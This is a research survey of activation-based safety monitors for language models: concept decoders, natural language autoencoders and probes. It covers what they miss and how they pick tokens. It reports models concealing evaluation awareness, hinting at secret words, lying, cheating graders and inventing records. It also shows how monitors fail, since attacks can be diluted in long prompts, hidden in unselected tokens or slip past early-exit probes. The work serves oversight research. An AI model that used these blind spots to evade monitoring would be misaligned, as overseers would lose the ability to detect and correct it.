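The share is 94% for 20 features and 72% for 60. Suppose one of the 60 represents a suspicion that the conversation is a safety test, and it ranks 30th in strength. It makes up only 0.7% of the squared length. The monitor drops it and keeps stronger features, perhaps for the language, the genre, the grammar and the token itself. A monitor that kept 32 features would include it.

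Features that matter for safety may be strong or weak. A feature's strength is how much of the activation vector it accounts for. A weak feature can still have a large effect on later layers if their weights amplify it.

The loss may be less serious in practice, because a monitor usually reads many tokens, and a feature that ranks 30th at one token may rank 10th at another. The remaining features can also hint at a missing one. For example, a reader who sees features for exam questions and implausible names might guess that the conversation is a test. But that guess would be about the text, and wouldn't show that the model represents the conversation as a test.

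### Sixteen concepts per token

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a monitor with exactly this budget at the research organisation Transluce. It answers questions about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the model's activations:

1. An encoder takes the activation from layer 15 at each token and, like a TopK autoencoder, keeps only the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 concepts.
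2. The encoder turns these 16 scores back into a vector.
3. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives these vectors as if they were tokens, followed by a question in ordinary text, and writes an answer.

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the decoder has to answer any question from the same 16 concepts. The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. Llama reads 32 tokens of a passage, and the decoder has to predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts at the last 16 of those 32. Afterwards, only the decoder trains on questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

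One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways. They gave the decoder the activations from each prompt, asked what the assistant was thinking about, and counted how often the answer showed awareness of the harmful request. On one of the simpler attacks, the decoder succeeded half the time with 16 concepts, and no other method reached 30%. On the most complicated attack, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

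Allowing 32 concepts instead of 16 also helped, without any retraining, so some of the concepts ranked 17th to 32nd must have been relevant, like the feature ranked 30th in the example. Allowing 64 could lower the success rate, probably because the decoder had never received so many in training.

The tripling is weaker evidence about the number of concepts than it seems, because Huang and colleagues removed the limit by giving the decoder the original activation, which also bypassed the dictionary. Part of the improvement may come from information that none of the 32,768 concepts covers, which a higher limit wouldn't recover. The comparison also used only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often each version would raise a false alarm.

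Other results suggest that 16 concepts are often enough. On questions about the user's age and gender, which the decoder hadn't been trained on, it eventually did about as well as LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads whole activations. Removing the limit helped a version with little training but harmed versions with more. In a third test, Huang and colleagues added a direction for a concept such as "oceans" to Llama's activations and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. With enough training, the decoder did as well with 16 concepts as without a limit. The encoder evidently learns to make better use of the 16 concepts as training continues.

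They also tried training with more than 16 concepts and found no significant improvement. This is limited evidence against using more concepts, because the published comparison measures how interpretable the concepts are. It also uses versions trained on only 18 million tokens, whereas awareness of the most complicated attack appeared only at about 72 million. Testing whether more concepts would help with that attack would require training a full-length version with 32 or 64 concepts and repeating the jailbreak test.

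Limiting the decoder to a few concepts also has advantages. A person can compare 16 concepts with the decoder's answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability, and a concept for legal or formal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. The decoder trained with the limit but run without it also detected jailbreaks better than LatentQA, which has the same architecture but was never limited. Huang and colleagues suggest that the limit forced the decoder to attend to finer distinctions.

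### Descriptions in ordinary English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of concepts with English text. Their natural language autoencoder, developed at the AI company Anthropic, is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes an activation from it. Training minimises the average error

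$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\;\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length one, $z$ is the description, and AV and AR are the verbaliser and the reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this with a sparse autoencoder, whose features get their labels only later, when someone inspects them. Here the code is already in English.

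Both models first learn from summaries. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reads snippets of text and writes what a model might be thinking about at the end of each. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60% to 80% by making descriptions that allow better reconstructions more likely. Without the first stage, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even though the reconstructions improved.

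The budget here is a maximum number of tokens, which is under 500 for Anthropic's models and 150 for the versions that Bazzani and Mossing trained on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). If readable English carries about 4 bits per token, 150 tokens carry about 600 bits, roughly three times the number needed to name 16 concepts out of 32,768.

A description can be shorter than the maximum, but little in the standard training encourages this, so in practice every activation gets a description of about the same size. The summaries from the first stage all list a similar number of features (four or five for Anthropic's models, two or three for Bazzani and Mossing's), whether the snippet ends in a comma or a name. A second term in the reinforcement learning keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from those summaries.

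These descriptions have been useful to auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as an evaluation. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being evaluated. They also found them in 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

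But the descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might produce the name of a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several tokens are more often true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

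Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy at the end of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For example, the ordinary verbaliser named specific genres when describing a music listing, but the verbaliser trained with the reward throughout described a text with "genre or impression elements".

### How many words the reconstruction needs

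Penalising length shows how many of these words help to rebuild the activation. In an experiment with autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, the verbaliser's reward fell by λ for every token it wrote. With λ = 0.002, a 20-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.04, so it is worth writing only if it improves the reconstruction reward by more than that. Descriptions became about 40% shorter, and the fraction of variance explained fell by only 0.015. With λ = 0.001, they became 28% shorter and the fraction rose by 0.007. With λ = 0.03, they shrank to a few words from the end of the text, and occasionally to nothing.

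Many words in an ordinary description therefore contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. How much content disappeared is less clear, because the shorter descriptions may convey the same things in fewer words. The experiment used one fairly small model and 250 training steps, and with the two small penalties the descriptions were still getting shorter when training ended. The reconstructor was also frozen by mistake during reinforcement learning, though a corrected repeat with two of the penalties gave similar results.

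Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction became substantially worse when they condensed finished descriptions to two or three sentences. The change of wording alone can't explain the drop, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm. This result is compatible with the previous one, even though they seem to point in opposite directions. A verbaliser trained with a penalty can learn which words the reconstructor needs, whereas whoever condenses a finished description has to guess.

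The average saving also doesn't show whether every activation can be described in fewer words. Suppose that half of the activations need 50 tokens and the other half need 130. The average is 90, which is 40% below a maximum of 150, but half of the activations still need nearly the maximum. Plotting the lengths of the penalised descriptions for different kinds of token could show whether the saving is uneven.

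In principle, such a penalty already lets the length of a description vary with the activation, just as the penalty on each active feature lets their number vary in a JumpReLU autoencoder. The verbaliser should keep writing as long as another sentence improves the reconstruction score by more than it adds to the penalty. An untested proposal would extend this to several levels of detail. The verbaliser would write a rough description, then a marker, then finer details, then another marker, and so on, so a reader in a hurry could stop at the first marker. Training would score the reconstruction at each marker and penalise the tokens written since the last one.

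The verbaliser would choose where to put the markers. Scoring every description at fixed points, such as after 16 tokens, would bring back the original problem, because 16 tokens are enough for some activations but not for others. It might also encourage cramped, unnatural wording.

*AnyBottle* (2026) introduces a similar method for classifiers. It puts concepts in order so that a classifier can make its prediction from the first few, and the classifier uses fewer of them for inputs on which it is confident. A safety monitor that followed this rule would look least closely at inputs that seem harmless, including harmful ones that are well disguised.

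### Spaces and commas are harder than words

If a fixed-size description loses the most information from the activations that hold the most, those activations should have the highest reconstruction errors. In 40,000 descriptions of activations from Gemma 3 12B, half from ordinary documents and half from chats, activations at spaces and punctuation marks were much harder to reconstruct than those at whole words.

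This fits the evidence that some models collect context at punctuation and line breaks. An activation at a line break might hold the topic, the structure of the document and a rhyme for the next line, which is more than a few sentences can cover. A simpler explanation is that a description usually names the final token, and the reconstructor is a language model that can work out much of a typical activation for "rhythmic" from the word alone. Naming a space helps much less, because a space can occur in any kind of text.

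Another result supports the simpler explanation. These descriptions usually have three paragraphs, with the last about the final token. Removing the last paragraph made the reconstruction much worse, while removing the first two did little harm. Much of the reconstruction therefore depends on the final token, and the activations where that token helps least are hard to reconstruct whether or not they hold more information.

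Sparse autoencoders seem to rank the tokens in the opposite order. Dooms and Wilhelm found lower errors at frequent tokens, and commas and spaces are among the most frequent. A high error therefore shows that an activation is hard for one tool to describe, not necessarily that it holds a lot of information.

One could separate the two explanations by training a second reconstructor that receives only the final token and comparing its errors with those of the first. Suppose the error at a comma falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the reconstructor also gets the description, and the error at a word falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The description has supplied more information about the comma than about the word, even though the comma still has the larger error.

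### One description for many tokens

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computation to run. Anthropic's version writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to save computation by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average, so one fixed-size description has to cover the whole window.

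The effect of averaging activations depends on how long the information lasts. Over a window of 16 tokens, a feature present at only one shrinks to a sixteenth of its strength. A feature present at all 16 keeps its full strength, while the unrelated parts of the activations partly cancel.

Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects. Some of their test models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The descriptions revealed the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere, and averaging over more tokens made them reveal it less. In another test, a model invented a record because a tool it needed was broken, and then didn't admit it. Signs of the invention were about equally likely in descriptions of any token in the invented passage. In this test, averaging over more tokens helped until the window extended beyond the passage.

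A fixed-size summary of many tokens therefore preserves lasting information better than brief information, much as a fixed-size summary of one activation preserves strong features better than weak ones. Training on averaged activations reduced the loss for wide windows, but a thought that appears at a single token is still easy to miss.

### Would a longer description say more?

A limit on size is one of four reasons *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists for why a description can be incomplete. The other three are that the decoder may not match the activations well, may have had too little supervision, or may write what is likely in a text instead of what the activation contains.

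Much of the reconstruction may not require reading the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose verbaliser read the activations at those 12 positions. That verbaliser often copied the text. Its longest match averaged 11 tokens in a row, compared with 3 for the standard verbaliser, which reads one activation. A description that quotes the recent text can therefore score well while giving the monitor little that isn't already in the transcript.

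This is a version of what *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls the usual objection to such tools, that they rewrite the nearby text instead of reading the activation. The paper also has evidence that the descriptions do more than copy. When models were trained to keep a word secret and never say it, verbalisers trained only on the original models still stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Bazzani and Mossing also report that Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's native language, a blogger's age or a book's period from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a strong monitor may gain less from the descriptions.

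Reading a different layer can recover information that was missing from a description, without making the description longer. For six of the models with a secret word, the same verbaliser revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, even though it was trained only on layer 24.

Longer training did not always make better use of the available words either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem and less useful for dating a book. The length limit stayed the same throughout, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for reconstruction displaced information useful for auditing. If so, a longer description might have room for both, but training would still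 favour whatever reduces the reconstruction error most.

### A hint that no description mentions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that size isn't the main limit. It tests whether descriptions reveal why a model gave an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases, the hint changed the answer. In matched control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model had already given without it. The prompts look alike in both kinds of case, and only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

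Denamganaï then trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart from the activation just before the answer. The questions came from MMLU and from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation:

| Model | Probe on MMLU | Probe on WMDP | Descriptions that mention a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0 of 465 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0 of 630 |

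The probe could have used a shortcut, because a hint that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while a control hint usually pointed to the right one. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test on MMLU questions that the model got wrong even without a hint, where every hint points to a wrong option. The probe for Qwen still scored 0.84, but the estimate is uncertain because there were few such questions.

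The descriptions covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. They probably also had room to mention a hint, which takes only about five words. In the length-penalty experiment, although it used a different Qwen model, more than a quarter of the words could be removed without reducing the variance explained.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoder. The probe was trained on labelled examples for this one question, while the verbaliser had to describe the activation without being given the question. Denamganaï also chose, from nine positions in the text, the one where the probe worked best, so a description at another position might mention the hint. But a monitor's users will often also lack labelled examples of the problem they need to find.

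### Variance is not importance

All these autoencoders learn to explain variance, but an important feature can account for very little of it. For example, a feature might be active at one token in a thousand and make up 5% of the variance there. If every token has the same total variance, describing this feature perfectly raises the fraction of variance explained by 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The loss of 0.015 in the length-penalty experiment is 300 times as large, so the shorter descriptions could have omitted 300 such features without a greater loss.

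The score also doesn't depend on whether the words mean what a reader thinks they mean. Denamganaï proves this with a simple argument. Suppose the verbaliser's descriptions go through a fixed substitution σ, which could for instance swap "rewarded" and "punished" everywhere, and the reconstructor reverses the substitution before it computes the activation. The two changes cancel:

$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}$

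Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the description now believes the opposite. The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders develop such private codes. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another model family used the descriptions to distinguish true accounts of a conversation from false ones at least as well as the original reconstructor did.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, is closer to what can happen in practice. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another that started from deliberately implausible descriptions. The fraction of variance explained was nearly the same, at 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. A language model judged few of either one's claims plausible, but the share was 7.6% for the first and only 0.7% for the second.

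Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the autoencoder's descriptions. For about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and then false versions with one or two facts changed. Another language model had to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's description. Some versions are easier to rule out than others even without evidence, so Denamganaï used the score with an unrelated description as a baseline and reported how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the right description closed. It closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the transcript closed over 90%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from, so they seem to preserve the gist of an activation but lose most of the details.

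*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately instead of giving the whole description a single score. It compares what the reconstructor can recover with what a newly trained linear probe can read from the activation. If the probe can read a fact missing from the description, the verbaliser left out information that was available. If the probe also fails, the activation may lack the fact or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

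Such probes could also show whether the length limit matters more at some tokens than at others. One could train verbalisers with limits of 75, 150 and 300 tokens and count how many of the facts that probes detect appear in each description. If descriptions omit facts because of the limit, raising it should add the most facts at tokens where the probes detect the most. If the longer descriptions only quote more of the text, the training objective is the more likely cause.

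## Monitors that read some tokens more closely than others

The released natural language autoencoders write 130 tokens per activation on average, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 1.3 million tokens. Anyone monitoring a model this way has to pick a few tokens to describe. A linear probe uses little enough compute to run at every token, but the monitor then has to combine thousands of scores into one decision, and it may use slower checks only for unclear cases.

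### Choosing which tokens to describe

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether a cheap calculation can find the useful tokens in advance. The experimenters described every token in four collections of transcripts, using autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B:

- In OpenPromptInjection, an attacker has hidden an instruction in a text that the model is supposed to process, such as a film review.
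- In Tensor Trust, people try to hijack a model that has orders to protect an access code.
- Liars' Bench contains lying and honest replies, here only from Gemma 27B and Llama.
- The last collection comes from twelve fine-tuned models, each of which hints at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it.

Another language model read each of the 4.7 million descriptions separately and judged whether it was about the threat. In OpenPromptInjection, descriptions of tokens inside the hidden instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the threat as descriptions of other tokens in the same message. For Llama, the rates were 23.3% inside the instruction and 0.6% elsewhere. In Liars' Bench, only 3% to 5% of the descriptions of lying replies mentioned deception, but that was eight or nine times the rate for honest replies. Tensor Trust showed no similar difference between tokens,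 because descriptions of a model protecting its code also counted as being about the threat.

As a control, three copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on a different secret word, read identical prompts that contained none of the words. Descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the activations. In the Llama copies, the word appeared more often in descriptions of the user's message (21%) than of the model's reply (15%), so a monitor that described only replies would miss some of the most informative tokens.

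The experimenters computed thirteen signals at every token to predict which descriptions would be relevant. Four came from the next-token probabilities, four from attention and five from the size of the activations or how much they changed. They compared these signals with a simple classifier that doesn't run the model and uses only a token's position and whether it belongs to the system message, a user message, a reply or the formatting in between. This classifier beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and collection.

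Here is how well it did when the budget allowed descriptions of only 5% of the tokens, which is about 4 to 13 descriptions for a typical transcript. All figures are shares of the success rate from describing every token:

| Collection | At least one relevant description, random tokens | At least one, chat structure | At least three, chat structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
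| Secret-word models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Chat structure reached 81.3% on Liars' Bench, where relevant descriptions are rare and scattered. The last column matters because claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable.

The figure for OpenPromptInjection probably overstates performance. The system message states the model's real task, and the judge often mistook descriptions of that task for descriptions of a hidden instruction. As a result, it marked descriptions as relevant at 28% to 47% of positions in the system message, a higher rate than inside the hidden instruction for every model. A classifier that can identify which tokens belong to the system message can therefore succeed without finding the attack. Each collection also puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, which real attackers don't have to do.

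Uncertainty about the next token was a poor guide to which tokens were relevant. None of the signals based on next-token probabilities came first in any combination. Output entropy was low at the relevant tokens of a hidden instruction, because the instruction is fluent text that the model predicts easily. When a model was withholding a word, the relevant tokens had high entropy, because the model is uncertain about the next token where that word would go. An entropy rule tuned on one of these threats would do worse than random choice on the other.

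Of the thirteen signals, those computed from the activations did best, but they could fail completely when only one token could be chosen. In five combinations, the best signal always ranked a token with enormous activation values first, such as the opening marker, and that token's description was never relevant. Mixing two signals often avoided this. With eight descriptions per transcript and Tensor Trust excluded, an average of 49% were relevant when chosen by chat structure, 39% when chosen by the best mixtures, and 19% when chosen at random. Within the same part of the conversation, the signals did predict which tokens had relevant descriptions, so adding them to chat structure might still help.

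### Asking a question to gather the evidence

*Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bowkis and Africa, 2026) creates an informative token instead of searching for one. Qwen and Gemma models read transcripts of coding agents, some of which had cheated by exploiting how their task was graded. Bowkis and Africa then described the reading model's activations at eight evenly spaced tokens. Most descriptions covered only the local format, such as command-line output, and for one task they were nearly identical for a cheating run and an honest run. Choosing tokens by how much attention they received didn't help.

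Asking the model whether the agent had cheated, then describing the activation at its yes-or-no answer, worked at least as well. Attention at that token can draw on the whole transcript, so the question gathers the evidence at a known position, but the auditor has to know what to ask. Bowkis and Africa also needed a classifier trained on labelled descriptions to get most of the benefit, and a direct probe at the same token did better overall.

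### Combining scores across tokens

A linear probe gives each token j a score $s_j = w^\top x_j$, where $x_j$ is the activation and $w$ a learned direction. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares the common ways to turn these scores into one. A monitor can take their mean, their maximum or the score at the last token. It can also average the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. An attention probe learns a weight for each token instead:

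$\sum_j a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \dfrac{e^{q^\top x_j}}{\sum_i e^{q^\top x_i}}$

where $q$ is a second learned direction. Consider three texts of 100 tokens, and suppose for simplicity that $q^\top x_j$ equals the score $s_j$:

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Attention | Best window of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: one token in the middle scores 8, the rest 0 | 0.08 | 8 | 0 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
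| Harmful: every token scores 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless: one stray token scores 3, the rest 0 | 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The maximum finds the concentrated evidence but ranks the harmless text above the one with thinly spread evidence. The mean does the reverse: it finds the spread evidence easily, but the concentrated evidence hardly stands out from the stray token. Attention and windows separate both harmful texts from the harmless one. (The last token is less blind in practice than in this example, because its activation can contain information from earlier tokens.)

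Real probes show the same pattern. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was to detect high-stakes conversations, and whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on the whole of it. The best mean probe scored an AUROC of 0.774 on this task, the attention probe 0.755 and the last-token probes 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

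The probes ranked differently for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, such as the country a city is in. The best last-token probe scored 0.879 on new maths examples, and the mean probes came last because they averaged that word with the shared template. The attention probe remained competitive by learning which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer.

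But a probe needs suitable training data to learn which tokens to weight most. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did consistently worse than mean probes when the classes were unbalanced, and balancing the classes helped substantially. A probe's direction may also work only at the kind of token it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token did worse when the experimenters applied them to every token and took the maximum score. The paper notes that a direction fitted on all the tokens might have done better.

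### Attacks in very long prompts

The choice matters most when an attack is a tiny part of a long prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some of the test prompts contained whole code repositories and ran to around 900,000 tokens. The probes process each activation in slightly different ways, but the main difference is how they combine tokens:

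| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum for each of several learned directions | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, then the best window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The earlier example shows why attention fails here. Suppose the first harmful text grows to 900,000 tokens and all the added tokens score 0. Each added token gets a tiny weight, but together they outweigh the harmful token, and the result falls from 7.7 to 0.03. The maximum stays at 8, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% in a text of 100 tokens and 59% in one of 900,000. A window limits both problems,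 because distant tokens can't dilute the evidence and one stray token can't easily raise the average of ten.

Attention probes can avoid dilution. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to an attention probe's training data, it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, with 1.2% false alarms, but training took 22 times the resources. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

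### One set of features for a whole turn

For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each average with about 128 active features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with the same limit would have about 128 at every token.

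Averaging changes which features the autoencoder learns. In one conversation, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95 instead of 88. The turn-averaged autoencoder had an active feature for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary autoencoder's strongest features covered digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also compared the two kinds of feature on 2,000 turns.

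They reduced the ordinary features to a list of 128 per turn by taking each feature's maximum over the tokens. Given only a list, a language model identified the right turn among ten 95.0% of the time with the ordinary features and 73.9% with the turn-averaged ones. But when it had to choose the list that described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 79.7% of the time. Averaging preserves the general character of a turn but loses the details that distinguish it. The completeness test favors the average because it used a summary of properties such as topic, form and tone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which gives a short account of the same work, presents it as preliminary.

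The turn-averaged autoencoder still found sensible topics in documents about 150 times as long as its average training example. Detecting an attack in such a document is harder, because a 20-token instruction makes up only 1/1,500 of an average over 30,000 tokens. Der and colleagues acknowledge that their method weights every token equally even though models may concentrate information at full stops or at the end of a name. They leave the effect of this to future work. Testing a weighted average, like the one an attention probe uses, would be a natural next step.

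### More calculation for unclear cases

A monitor can also vary how much calculation it does for each text. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe that starts with a linear score and adds more terms if the result is unclear:

$s_n(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}^\top z)^k$

Here $z$ is the average activation over a prompt, and $w_0$, $w$, $\lambda$ and $u$ are learned. The linear score adds up separate pieces of evidence, while the later terms can respond to combinations, such as a dangerous chemical together with a request for instructions. Oldfield and colleagues trained the terms one at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the probe gives a usable prediction after each term.

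After each term, the probe converts its score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. With a setting of 0.1, it stops if the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise it adds the next term, up to the fifth. Oldfield and colleagues tested it on harmful and harmless prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct:

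| Model | Linear probe | Neural network of equal size | All five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

With early stopping, the probe often did about as well as with all five terms while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. However, the improvement is at most 1.4 points. The probe also can't give more weight to a single token, because it averages the activations before computing the first term. If averaging weakens the signal from an attack in a long prompt, the later terms have little signal left to detect.

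Kramár and colleagues used a much stronger second stage. Their window probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt itself. Alone, the probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either had alone. They also report that a combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies that it passed on only about 2% of prompts, if all prompts cost the same to read. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

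### When the cheap check is wrong

Suppose a well-disguised harmful prompt gets a linear score of −3 from Oldfield and colleagues' probe, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. With a setting of 0.1, the probe classifies the prompt as harmless and never computes the terms that might have caught it. A monitor that always ran all five terms would use more compute but would not skip those terms. Its compute use would also be predictable, whereas an attacker could make an adaptive monitor use much more compute by sending many borderline prompts.

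For probes, then, it makes sense to score every token and use adaptive selection only for a second stage that needs more compute. Describing every token in English takes too much compute even for a first pass, so a selector is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to choose all the tokens that get described. Suppose a monitor can describe 20 tokens per transcript, 10% of all possible descriptions would reveal the threat, and the choices are independent. Random choice then finds the threat 88% of the time. A selector that raises the share of revealing descriptions to 50% finds it almost always, but misses any threat that an attacker hides in tokens it never selects.

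If the selector chooses 15 of the tokens and the other five are chosen at random, the monitor still almost always finds the threat when the selector works, and finds it 41% of the time when the selector fails. Someone could also learn how often the selector misses something by checking whether the descriptions of the random tokens reveal threats that the descriptions of the selected tokens don't.

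## Whether an unusually complex internal state can be spotted

A monitor that can describe only a few tokens needs a way to choose them. One proposal is to flag any unusually complex activation. A model deceiving its user may have to represent both the truth and the lie, and a model that suspects it is being tested may represent things it wouldn't in an ordinary conversation. Unlike a trained probe, this method needs no examples of the problem, so it might catch problems nobody has thought of yet.

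### Four possible alarms

| Signal | What it would pick up | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Many active features | An unusual number of dictionary features at once | An autoencoder that lets the count vary |
| High reconstruction error | Content that the dictionary describes badly | Any autoencoder |
| High local dimension | An activation whose neighbours spread out in many directions | Activations from other texts |
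| Late exit | A prediction that keeps changing until the last layers | A way to read early predictions |

An unusually complex internal state should raise the number of active features if the autoencoder's dictionary has features for the unusual content, and should raise the reconstruction error if it doesn't. A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active features, so only the error can rise.

Late exit looks like the weakest candidate, because it would flag ordinary code, such as the start of the Python loop that Elhoushi and colleagues tested.

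### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

The number of active features rises when the input stops making sense. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, scrambled texts and images before giving them to transformers. The more they scrambled the input, the more features were active, especially in the middle layers.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, then built an alarm from this effect. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories without typos, using one token per character, and added a typo to a chosen share of the words. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more distinct features were active over a passage. Their alarm combines the features with the reconstruction error:

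$F(x) = \dfrac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\dfrac{1-p_i}{p_i}$

Here $Dz$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$, $s$ is the median error on the training data, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often it is active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active one time in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its strength. The score is therefore more like the length of a variable-length code than a plain count.

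They compared it with output entropy and with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between directions. These are the AUROCs for telling mistyped passages from clean ones:

| Signal | 20% of words mistyped | 80% of words mistyped |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error combined | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
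| Output entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

This success came under easy conditions. Each score is an average over a whole passage, and a score for a single token would be much noisier. The model's training data also contained no typos. Llama 3.1 8B's training data surely contained many, and its scores for clean and mistyped stories overlapped more, even when 80% of the words were mistyped.

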